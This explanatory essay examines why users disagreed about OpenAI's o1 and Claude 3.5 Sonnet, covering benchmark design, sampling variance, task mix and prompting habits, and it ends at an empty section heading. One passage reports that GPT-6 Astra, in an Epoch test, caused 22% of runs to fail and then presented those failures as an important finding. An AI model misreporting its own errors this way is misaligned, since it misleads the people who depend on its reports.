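# Why users disagreed about OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude, and how far comparisons between AI models can be trusted

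## The two models and what users said about them

OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were large language models, programs that learn from a very large amount of text and then write new text, including computer code, a small piece at a time. Both were on the market in late 2024 and early 2025, and many programmers used both. Experienced users disagreed about which was better. The disagreement was notable because people often described the difference as huge, and some knew that others had reached the opposite conclusion but could not understand why.

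Anyone who picks a model or tries to judge how fast AI is improving relies on test scores and on reports from people who use the models daily. For o1 and Claude, these two kinds of evidence often conflicted, and users also disagreed with each other.

### The versions and their dates

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the earlier of the two models, on 20 June 2024 and offered it free on its website. The company reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of fixing and extending real code, compared with 38% for Anthropic's previous best model. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that morning in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that it was probably the best model available. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index. Its page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* ranks the model first of the 60 the group tracked at the time.

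OpenAI followed on 12 September with o1-preview, a reasoning model. A chat model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o, starts answering as soon as it has read the question. A reasoning model first works through the problem at length in writing, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this ability to reinforcement learning, in which, roughly, the model makes many attempts at problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

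This kind of training works best where somebody can check the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that developers could train models to reason only on tasks with an objectively right answer, such as calculations and puzzles. For everything else, they could train a model to imitate people or to win their approval. So there was reason from the start to expect o1 to be strong in mathematics and some kinds of programming, and perhaps no better elsewhere. OpenAI (2024) itself said at the launch that it expected GPT-4o to remain more capable "for many common cases" in the near term.

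The working-out also takes time and costs money. On the day the new models came out, Willison (2024) described them as a trade-off rather than a simple step up from GPT-4o. Subscribers to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, could at first send o1-preview 30 messages a week, a limit OpenAI raised to 50 a few days later. The headline result in OpenAI's announcement, a rank in the 89th percentile in programming contests, was for o1 itself, which the public could not yet use. The o1-preview model that subscribers tried was an early version of it.

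On 22 October Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model and kept the name. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the new version solved 49.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in public software, while the old one solved 33.4%. Anthropic added that the new score beat every publicly available model, including o1-preview. From that day, two snapshots (fixed, dated versions of a model) shared the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users made up labels for the newer one, such as "Sonnet 3.6" and "Sonnet 3.5.1", but many just wrote "Claude".

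OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported the launch and a new subscription at $200 a month. The subscription included o1 pro mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes as a version of o1 that uses more computing power to think harder.

| Model | First public use | Name for developers | End of developer access |
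|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first) | 20 June 2024 | claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | 28 October 2025 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 28 July 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second) | 22 October 2024 | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | 28 October 2025 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | o1-2024-12-17 | 23 October 2026 |
| o1 pro | 5 December 2024 | o1-pro-2025-03-19 | 23 October 2026 |

The withdrawal dates come from the two companies' schedules, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*. By November 2026, OpenAI had dropped o1 and o1 pro from its list of upcoming shutdowns. Newer models have long overtaken all five. In December 2026, Epoch AI's *o1-preview* ranked that model 151st of 247, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 164th of 248.

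### The reports

Users disagreed about the two models in an autumn 2024 thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose between AI models. The user who started the thread, *O1-preview vs Claide-3.5-sonnet*, had tried both on design, implementation and debugging and found o1-preview "much superior". With Claude and GPT-4o, this user kept going in circles, fixing one thing and breaking another. But the user noted that people online considered Claude the most advanced model for coding, and wrote, "I wonder if I am doing something wrong." The first reply said that o1-preview was subpar for code and that people were overlooking o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version.

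Other Cursor users divided their work between models. The one who started *Using o1-Preview When All Else Fails* worked with Sonnet or GPT-4o until the model began to suggest edits that were already in the file, or to alternate between the same two failing fixes. Switching to o1-preview then usually solved the problem, at about 40 cents a message. Another participant used o1-preview for nearly everything, at a cost of around $100 a month. This user worked with large codebases and data analyses, was "confused" by published test results that put Sonnet ahead, and still preferred o1-preview after the new Sonnet was released.

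On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the person who started the *Ask HN* thread in November 2024 called opinions on the two models "divided + all over the place". The replies were divided too, but some of them shared a pattern. One programmer found Sonnet good at generating code and o1-preview good at debugging and at tracing how files depend on one another. A second agreed, saying that Sonnet was great at starting a project but then went astray, and that o1 was useful for getting it back on track.

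Users made their strongest claims about o1 pro. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of first reactions in *o1 Turns Pro* in December 2024. A developer called Sully had several models restructure a complicated codebase and described the difference between Claude, Google's Gemini, o1 and o1 pro as "night and day". McKay Wrigley gave four models a screenshot of a financial website and asked each to reproduce it in code in a single attempt. Wrigley said of o1 pro, "It's way better, and it's not close." A user named William reported that o1 pro had rewritten a file that no earlier model had come close to handling.

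In the same collection, Kakachia777 compared o1 pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and preferred Sonnet for coding because its code was easier to maintain. Kakachia777 found o1 pro somewhat better at hard reasoning, but by less than others said, and recommended it only for specialised, PhD-level work. TPIronside also found Sonnet's code cleaner, but would use o1 pro for subtle errors and obscure libraries.

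Some users saw little benefit from the newer models. In early 2025, a founder of a start-up whose software scans code for security flaws wrote that moving from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the previous summer had improved the product at once. The October Sonnet brought a small gain and the next Claude model a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the company's private test results or to its developers' ability to find bugs. Founders of other start-ups had described the same experience in conversation. The founder's account deserves some weight because the company had a financial stake in the answer and ran its own tests. However, the first Sonnet had already begun to push the test scores towards their ceiling, which left less room for later models to show progress.

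In *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent*, Pike (2025) describes coding with Claude Sonnet almost every day for a year. Pike thought o1 was technically impressive but too slow and expensive for daily work, and so stayed with Claude.

Users disagreed about later models too. When OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, a participant in the Cursor thread *o3-mini looks promising on the benchmarks but is it good in practice* wrote that some people found it wonderful while others completely struggled with it. Later that year, the user who started *Opus Max (500usd) No Fix vs GPT o3 Fixed in 3 msgs* reported spending about $500 and a day and a half on a bug with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before OpenAI's o3 fixed it for about $2.

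### Different comparisons under the same names

Much of this conflict shrinks once it is clear which version of o1 each person used. The Cursor users who praised "o1" in the autumn had o1-preview, while Sully and Wrigley had o1 pro. Another of Mowshowitz's contributors, who found o1 much better than Claude at debugging a card game, was using o1, "not pro". Mowshowitz thought o1-preview wasn't worth using in most cases, but later warmly recommended o1 and o1 pro. The developer Nick Dobos said that o1-preview's slowness had been half the reason to use Sonnet and that the faster o1 removed that reason, so a preference like this can change without either model giving better answers.

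Two versions of Claude Sonnet shared the same name. The first Cursor thread is undated, so its author may have meant either one. According to Anthropic, the newer version solved nearly 50% more tasks on SWE-bench Verified than the older one. Reports from December are less ambiguous, because the October version had by then replaced the first one for ordinary users.

People also used the models in different settings. At launch, o1 pro was available only in a chat window, with no link to a code editor or the web. A contributor to Mowshowitz's collection who was used to Cursor asked whether people coding with o1 really pasted in all the relevant files and then pasted the answer back, and some did. Wrigley eventually settled on giving o1 pro one large, fully described request and then making the small follow-up changes with Sonnet inside Cursor. This way of working suits o1 pro better than making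 forty small edits in an afternoon, when the user mostly notices the waiting. The security start-up differed from both kinds of user because its own software sent the requests.

So "o1 is far better" and "Claude is better for coding" could both be honest descriptions, the first of a bug that had taken all day and the second of the rest of the week's work. This doesn't explain every disagreement. Sully and Kakachia777 both compared o1 pro with Claude on programming within days of o1 pro's release, and one found o1 pro far better while the other preferred Sonnet.

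### What could explain the rest

The most obvious explanation is that users gave the models different tasks, and benchmarks show how much that could matter. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Epoch AI lists o1-preview at 82% and the June Sonnet at 52% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. On Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, Sonnet scored higher, with 18% to o1-preview's 10%. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested versions of both models.

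The wording of the prompt, the text a user or program gives to a model, may also matter. Prompting habits that suit a chat model may not suit a reasoning model. Ben Hylak, a developer who at first disliked o1, changed his mind after changing how he prompted it. Another developer of security software, who had seen the same lack of progress as the start-up founder, did not know whether to blame the reasoning models or prompts that nobody had yet adapted to them.

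Users often reach a model through a scaffold, a program that gives the model instructions and tools and controls when it stops. Cursor's editing assistant is one example. When o1-preview launched, developers could not use function calling (the standard way for a model to request a tool) or system messages (which carry a program's standing instructions) with it. A scaffold that relied on either could not run o1-preview the same way it ran Claude.

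Chance alone can also lead users to opposite verdicts. A model normally picks each piece of its text partly at random, which is called sampling, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The apparent gap between two models therefore depends on how repeated attempts are scored. Riley Goodside, another of Mowshowitz's contributors, had the impression that things which worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time on o1 pro. If those rates held exactly for each task in a set, and attempts were independent, pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, would be 50% for o1 and 90% for o1 pro. Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts, would be 99.9% for o1 and practically 100% for o1 pro. When OpenAI launched o1 pro, it counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four of four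 attempts, a rule that would give scores of about 6% and 66%.

Two people who each try o1 once on such a task will get opposite results half the time. More trials help, but slowly. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the value it estimates, considering only the sources of chance that were counted. If a user tries ten tasks and o1 succeeds on five, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

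Scores can also mislead because of contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The model may then do better on the test than on new work of the same kind. The security founder suspected that contamination explained part of the gap between published progress and the company's experience.

Some of the disagreement may come from users' priorities rather than from facts. Kakachia777 valued code that is easy to maintain, and William wanted a rewrite that worked. Two people with these priorities could agree on everything about the same pair of answers and still choose differently.

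Finally, the reports that reached the public were not a random sample. Someone who has just paid $200, or has just fixed a bug after losing a day to it, has more reason to post than someone who noticed little change. Mowshowitz introduced Wrigley as "always the most impressed person", and in an early poll of Mowshowitz's readers, a majority thought o1 pro was mostly not worth its price. Companies were also selective about which opinions they published. Anthropic's October announcement quotes only satisfied customers. Mowshowitz nonetheless advised readers to try the models themselves and mostly ignore the scores, as did several of the people he quoted.

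## Choosing the tasks

The closest thing to a neutral comparison of o1 and Claude came from the AI Safety Institutes of the United States and Britain, government bodies that test advanced AI models. In late 2024 they had access to o1 for a limited period before OpenAI released it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report results for o1 and four models already on the market: the June and October snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o. Compared with the October Sonnet, o1 did far better on some kinds of task and far worse on others.

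### How the institutes ran the test

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The tests covered biology, computer security, and software and AI development. In much of the testing the model worked as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions on a computer before giving its answer. The institutes' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it, added the output to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model submitted a solution or reached its limit on steps or time.

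Before the main run, staff tried the tests on a separate "development set" of tasks, checked the results for anything holding the model back, and changed the prompts and environments. They then ran the full tests, worked on the remaining faults, and ran the full tests again.

The institutes warned against using the results to rank the models or decide which one suits a real use, writing that the exercise "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". One reason was that the agent software might work better with some models than with others. Another was that the tests mostly gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, whatever it cost to run, although a user can often get better results by paying for more attempts.

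The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they said that a version better prepared for using tools might do better on many of the tests. The scores are therefore for an unfinished o1, and the version people paid for in December may have been better. The results still show how far the gap between two models can change from one kind of task to another, because all the models attempted the same tasks under much the same rules.

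### Large gaps in both directions

The British institute tested software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. Its main scores are pass@1 rates. In software engineering, o1 succeeded 50% of the time and the October Sonnet 67%, the best result of any model. In machine learning, both scored 2%. In general reasoning, o1 scored 57%, about level with o1-preview, the top scorer at 58%.

These figures are averages over "task families", each a group of variants of one task. Within general reasoning, some of the families had very large gaps:

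| Task family | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 2 | 44% | 29% | 33% |
| Hypothesis Testing | 84% | 51% | 82% |
| Calculate Profit | 57% | 93% | 70% |
| Bugged Tools | 24% | 72% | 73% |

GAIA consists of realistic questions for an AI assistant, which require web browsing and reasoning and sometimes involve images or other media. A level 2 question takes a human expert between 15 minutes and an hour. In Hypothesis Testing, the model has to work out what rule a function uses to return "true" or "false". In Calculate Profit, the model calculates how profitable various activities are. In Bugged Tools, the model has to answer questions correctly even if its tools are faulty.

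The GAIA result fits with others, since o1 also led Sonnet on GAIA's easier and harder levels and scored 73% to Sonnet's 41% on questions whose answers were somewhere in a stored collection of websites and papers. The Calculate Profit result is weaker evidence, because each model made only 30 attempts and the standard error of o1's score was 19 percentage points.

The gap on Bugged Tools is the largest in the table, but it may not reflect how the o1 that OpenAI released would perform. o1-preview scored 73%, level with Sonnet, and it is hard to see why its successor would be three times worse at coping with broken tools. The task depends on tool calls, and the test version of o1 had faults in its tool calling. The institute also scored answers automatically, so a minor formatting error could count as a failure. The institutes do not say that these problems caused the gap, and the faults did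 not hold o1 back everywhere, since it beat o1-preview on all three levels of GAIA. Still, the released o1 might well have matched Sonnet on this task.

Sonnet's lead in software engineering was uneven too. It built a simple web service on every attempt, while o1 did so on 80% of attempts. The two were nearly equal at repairing misconfigured Linux servers. Sonnet succeeded 82% of the time on the easier problems and 34% on the harder ones, compared with 78% and 35% for o1. In computer security, the ranking depended on which institute's exercises were used. With ten attempts at each exercise, o1 scored 45% on the American institute's set, compared with 35% for the best older model. On the easier part of the British institute's set, o1 scored 79% and the best older model scored 90%.

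Several forum users had found Sonnet better at writing code and o1-preview better at debugging. The British results do not show this. On fixing bugs in small software libraries, Sonnet scored 100%, o1-preview 95% and o1 90%. However, there were only two such tasks, and each takes an expert about half an hour, so they are not much like a bug that somebody has spent a whole day on.

Users also often took bugs to o1-preview after Sonnet had failed on them, which skewed the comparison in o1-preview's favor. Suppose that the two models are equally good, and that each solves any given bug half the time, independently of the other. A programmer gives 100 bugs to Sonnet, which fixes 50, and then gives the other 50 to o1-preview, which fixes 25. On the 50 bugs that both models tried, o1-preview succeeded 25 times and Sonnet never did. Someone who tried o1-preview first and Sonnet second would get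 the opposite impression. o1-preview may still have been better at debugging, but the fact that it fixed bugs Sonnet couldn't is weak evidence of that.

### Two users with the same results

The four task families in the table are enough to lead two users to confident and opposite verdicts. Suppose one user spends most of the week on research questions and working out hidden rules, another spends it mostly on profit calculations and unreliable tools, and both get exactly the success rates that the British institute measured.

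| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 2 | 40% of tasks | 10% of tasks |
| Hypothesis Testing | 40% | 10% |
| Calculate Profit | 10% | 40% |
| Bugged Tools | 10% | 40% |
| **Average success with o1** | **59.3%** | **45.2%** |
| **Average success with Sonnet** | **48.5%** | **74.0%** |

Each average weights the success rate on each of the four task families by that family's share of the work. For the first user and o1, this gives 0.4 × 44 + 0.4 × 84 + 0.1 × 57 + 0.1 × 24 = 59.3. The first user finds o1 better by about 11 percentage points, and the second finds Sonnet better by about 29. Neither has made a mistake or would learn anything by repeating the same week's work more carefully.

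o1's score on Bugged Tools may come from a fault in the test version. Replacing it with o1-preview's 73% raises the first user's average with o1 to 64.2% and the second user's to 64.8%. The first user still does better with o1 and the second with Sonnet, but the second user's gap shrinks from 29 points to 9. That remaining gap depends on 30 attempts at Calculate Profit, so it could easily be smaller or larger. Users can get opposite results even with less lopsided numbers, as long as each model is better at some tasks and the users differ in how much they do of each.

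### What an overall score hides

Any overall score uses some mix of tasks, as the two users do, and whoever calculates the score chooses the mix. The British institute gave each family of tasks equal weight. On the 14 families that take an expert less than an hour, this put o1 at 55% and the October Sonnet at 58%, with standard errors of 7 and 8 points. A reader who saw only these two scores would conclude that the models were about equally good, but the choice between them mattered a good deal to both of the imaginary users above.

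Other reasonable ways to average the same results give very different answers. Bugged Tools has 1,000 variants, and each model attempted each one ten times, so it accounts for 10,000 of each model's roughly 11,300 attempts at short tasks. If every attempt counted equally, o1 would score about 26% and Sonnet about 68%. Without Bugged Tools, o1 would be slightly ahead, with 58% to Sonnet's 57%. By pass@10 (with only three attempts at each GAIA question), the institute's equal-weight averages are 84% for o1 and 81% for Sonnet.

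Equal weighting is a sensible default when nobody knows what a reader will use the model for. But it gives two small debugging tasks as much influence as a thousand variants of Bugged Tools, and there is no reason to think anyone's work is divided that way. A person choosing a model would do better to ignore the average and look at the scores for the two or three families closest to their own work.

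### The companies' launch figures

In the results that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models in 2024, how o1 compared with Claude also depended on the task. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 and 45% for o1-preview, and Anthropic reported 16% for the October Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the companies reported 77% for o1, 73% for o1-preview and 65% for the October Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software bugs, OpenAI reported 48.9% for the version of o1 it released to developers in December, and Anthropic reported 49.0% for the October Sonnet.

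o1 led Sonnet by 58 points in competition mathematics and 12 points in science questions, but had no lead in repairing software. Each company ran its own tests in its own way, so the 12-point lead deserves some caution, but no ordinary difference in method would explain a 58-point lead. The pattern also fits John Schulman's remark about objectively right answers, since a competition problem has one correct number. Software tests also give a clear pass or fail, but a model has to read a lot of unfamiliar code to pass them, and reasoning at length did not put o1 ahead on that work.

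"Coding" also covers quite different tasks. OpenAI's headline result came from programming contests, which consist of short, self-contained puzzles. A programmer who read about that result and then used o1 to change an existing product was testing it on a different kind of task.

### The leading models in late 2026

The companies have since replaced these models several times, and which company's model is best still depends on the task. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index by 166 to 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also calculated the index separately for each field. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests, while Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. The two companies' strengths differ much as they did in 2024, but the gaps are smaller.

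Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026, and two organisations that combined many tests into one ranking disagreed about which was better. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first and Astra second. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but called it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This is defensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but it makes the ranking less helpful to someone who works in a planning office.

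Each of the two models also led on some tasks within Artificial Analysis's own results. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra led on scientific research done from the command line, building interactive 3D scenes and a small set of robotics tasks, while Fable 5.2 led on physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

The same release shows why a programmer could reasonably find a new model no better, or even worse, after its overall score has gone up. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released with Astra, gained 2 points on the overall index over the previous Sol. But it lost 3 points on the firm's separate index for coding agents, mainly because it did much worse on one component, where it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the overall index but none on the coding index.

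Coding makes up a quarter of the overall index. Artificial Analysis (2026) assigned the other three quarters to knowledge work, science, and a general category of facts and reasoning when it revised the index in October 2026. An earlier revision shows how such choices can change a comparison. On 3 September the firm said GPT-6 Astra performed similarly overall to OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index, in which Astra was 4 points ahead. The models had not changed, but the firm had added two tests of office work, dropped a science test that had become too easy, given more weight to tests with unpublished questions or answers, and improved some of the grading.

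The two added tests favored different models. On the first, which consists of questions about long professional documents, GPT-6 Astra got every part of the answer right on 33% of the questions, compared with 26% for Fable 5.1. On the second, which involves a project that would take weeks and includes thousands of files, Fable 5.1 scored higher. Both are tests of "knowledge work", so if a firm had added only one, the effect on the two models' scores would have depended on which one it chose.

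Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model guesses. Its test asks factual questions on many topics, and the "hallucination rate" is how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. At their highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the lower-ranked GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, though on an earlier version of the questions.

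For some users this number matters more than any other. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, which makes about 24 wrong answers. The second answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest, which makes 5. Someone who can check each answer quickly would probably choose the first model. Someone who has to rely on the answers would be much safer with the second, even though it gives fewer correct ones. In the October version of the index, avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5% of the total, so a fall in the rate from 92% to 51% would add only about 2 points to a model's overall score.

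To get closer to real work, Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October test used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

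Hong and her co-authors would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the tie did not mean that either model could do 65% of the work. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

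Astra's mistake would be easy to miss in a test that checks only whether the model produced a complete report. Hong and colleagues argue that high benchmark scores have had less economic effect than one might expect partly because benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade. If reasoning models like o1 improve most where answers are easy to check, and benchmarks contain mostly such tasks, then benchmark comparisons with Claude will tend to overstate how good o1 is at other work.

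Epoch repeated the exercise after the November releases. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the group's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped Epoch's own index. The choice of tasks affects these results too. Before publishing the October scores, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. Removing a task that a model can already do leaves more room to measure progress on the others, but it also means that the published average excludes the one task that Epoch had begun to automate.

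## Writing the prompts

Two people can prompt a model differently for the same task. Some differences should not matter, such as using a colon instead of a dash, or "answer the question" instead of "give your answer". People also differ in their habits, including how much they explain before asking, whether they prescribe a method, and whether they expect the result in one reply or ten. Researchers have long studied how wording and format affect a model's results, which they call prompt sensitivity. Habits have had less attention, but they probably contributed more to users' disagreement about o1 and Claude.

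### How one user changed his mind

Ben Hylak, the founder of a software company, subscribed to o1 pro as soon as OpenAI announced it. He thought it had to save only an hour or two of an engineer's time each month to repay the $200. After a day of using it, he concluded that it was "garbage". He waited five minutes for each answer, which was long, contradicted itself and included diagrams and lists of pros and cons he hadn't asked for. He said so on Twitter, and many people agreed. Others disagreed strongly and were amazed at how good the model was. Hylak took them seriously because they did practical work with these models, and the more he talked to them, the more he thought he had been using o1 wrong.

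He explained the mistake in January 2025 in *o1 isn’t a chat model (and that’s the point)*. With a chat model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a user can start with a simple question and a little background. The reply includes a question about the missing information or makes the gap obvious, and the user adds details and corrections until the result is right. Over time, users learn that short, lazy questions work well enough. o1 answered his lazy questions as written, with no follow-up questions about the background.

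Hylak began writing what he called briefs. He advised thinking of what would count as a lot of context and then giving ten times as much, including every fix that had already failed, the full layout of the company's databases, what the company does and what its in-house terms mean. He suggested talking about the problem into a phone for a minute or two and pasting in the transcript. After the context, he described exactly what result he wanted, asking for only one per request. He no longer told the model how to work, which he would have done with a chat model.

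With these briefs, o1 could usually write a whole file correctly on the first try. Hylak came to use it every day for his most important questions and thought it better in almost every way except cost and speed. But he found it bad at writing in a particular style, and it could not build an entire application without a lot more work.

Hylak's case shows that one person can reach opposite verdicts within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about how o1 compares with Claude. He does not report asking o1 his first day's questions again or giving Claude the new briefs. A brief that lists every failed fix would probably help Claude too, so some of the improvement he credited to o1 may have come from explaining the problem better.

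### What the companies advised

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* supports Hylak on the main point. It advises developers to be very specific about the goal, to keep instructions simple, and to leave out "think step by step", because a reasoning model does that anyway and the phrase can make results worse.

The guide and Hylak disagree on other points. OpenAI says that reasoning models often ask clarifying questions before they guess, but Hylak found that o1 did not. OpenAI also told developers whose programs add retrieved documents to a prompt to include only the most relevant ones, so that the model would not overcomplicate its answer. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this a big change from the usual practice of cramming in as much as possible. Users can follow both sets of advice, since someone who lists the fixes that failed knows that they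 matter, while a search program may add passages that don't. But Hylak also recommended pasting in every database layout, and much of that would be irrelevant to any one question. Neither he nor OpenAI gave measurements on this point.

Anthropic gave the opposite advice on step-by-step thinking for Claude models without built-in reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It told users to ask the model to write out its reasoning on complex tasks, and warned that "Without outputting its thought process, no thinking occurs!" A prompt that suits o1, with a goal and no method, therefore puts Sonnet at a disadvantage on a hard calculation, because Sonnet may go straight to an answer.

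A prompt that someone has refined on Claude over several weeks handicaps o1 in a different way. It contains instructions on method that o1 does not need, and it leaves out background the user normally supplies in later messages. The prompt suits o1 poorly because o1 is a reasoning model, not because OpenAI made it. When Anthropic later added a reasoning mode to Claude, its guide to that mode also recommended general instructions over a prescribed list of steps.

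*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on close relatives of the two models: o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with its reasoning mode off. One of the tests has 1,000 questions that require a calculation from a patient's medical notes. Replacing a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score from 21.0% to 35.3%, but o3-mini's only from 34.0% to 34.2%.

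That was the most extreme case. Across all seven benchmarks, the step-by-step prompt cut o3-mini's average lead from 6 points to 3, but on a set of graduate-level science questions, the lead grew from under 1 point to 5. o3-mini's score on those questions rose about 9 points. It rose just as much with a prompt that used the new layout but didn't ask for reasoning, so the layout seems to have caused the gain.

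Asking Claude to reason step by step does not always help, either. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic problems. The model scored 80% with an ordinary prompt, 72% with explicit instructions and a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 86% with the prompt that worked best.

The companies still give separate advice for each model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* directs readers to a different page for each recent Claude model and tells them to recheck any technique measured on one model before using it on another. It also recommends putting long documents at the top of a prompt, whereas Hylak, citing OpenAI's documentation, put them at the end for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests reconsidering old instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models. Users who keep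 such instructions when they switch models may blame the new model for answers that are too short.

### All at once or bit by bit

If Hylak's explanation is right, a reasoning model should do relatively well when it gets the whole task at the start, and relatively badly when the user reveals it over a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of giving a task in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces. In one split task, a school maths problem, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Another AI model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Each of 15 models attempted every task ten times whole and ten times split.

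| Task | Form | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | All at once | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| Writing a Python function | Bit by bit | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Writing commands for other software | All at once | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Writing commands for other software | Bit by bit | 60.2% | 33.3% |

On the Python tasks, the results match what Hylak would expect. o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, leads Claude by 8 points when the user writes a full brief but trails by 13 when the user explains the task a little at a time. The pattern reverses on commands for other software, and over all six kinds of task the two models' scores fell by about the same proportion, with o3 keeping 64% of its score and Claude 66%. The way a user writes prompts can therefore reverse a comparison on a particular kind of work, but the experiment does not support a general rule that conversation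 hurts reasoning models more.

The same experiment suggests that habits matter more than wording. In a third condition, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. This changed the wording and layout but not the timing, and o3 kept 98% of its score while Claude kept 100%. When the same information was spread over several messages, each model lost about a third of its score.

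Real conversations may go better than these simulated ones. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, and reports that rewriting the user's messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the loss. Correcting the model was a large part of how Hylak described working with Claude. Laban and colleagues, however, think their simulation understates the loss, because their users always provide all the necessary information in the end and never go off topic.

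Some newer models still have the problem. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 led the much older GPT-4o by 17 points on the first question but by only 9 on the third. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look things up before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all its performance when the question arrived in pieces.

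### Two attempts at the Putnam

In December 2024, two people tried o1 models on that month's Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students in North America. Jason Li, who had sat the exam, gave the questions to o1 and thought it had earned at least 60 of the 120 points, enough for roughly the top 2% of entrants. Dan Hendrycks then gave the same questions to o1 pro, which should have done at least as well, but people who saw its answers were less impressed. Hendrycks suspected that his prompt was worse, as Mowshowitz reported in *o1 Turns Pro*.

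He may have been right, but the model, the prompt and the people marking the answers all changed between the two trials. Putnam answers are proofs, and a strict marker gives few points for a correct result with a gap in the argument, so Li may just have marked more generously. It would have been much easier to tell if Hendrycks had also run Li's prompt on o1 pro and one person had marked all the answers.

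### Small changes of wording

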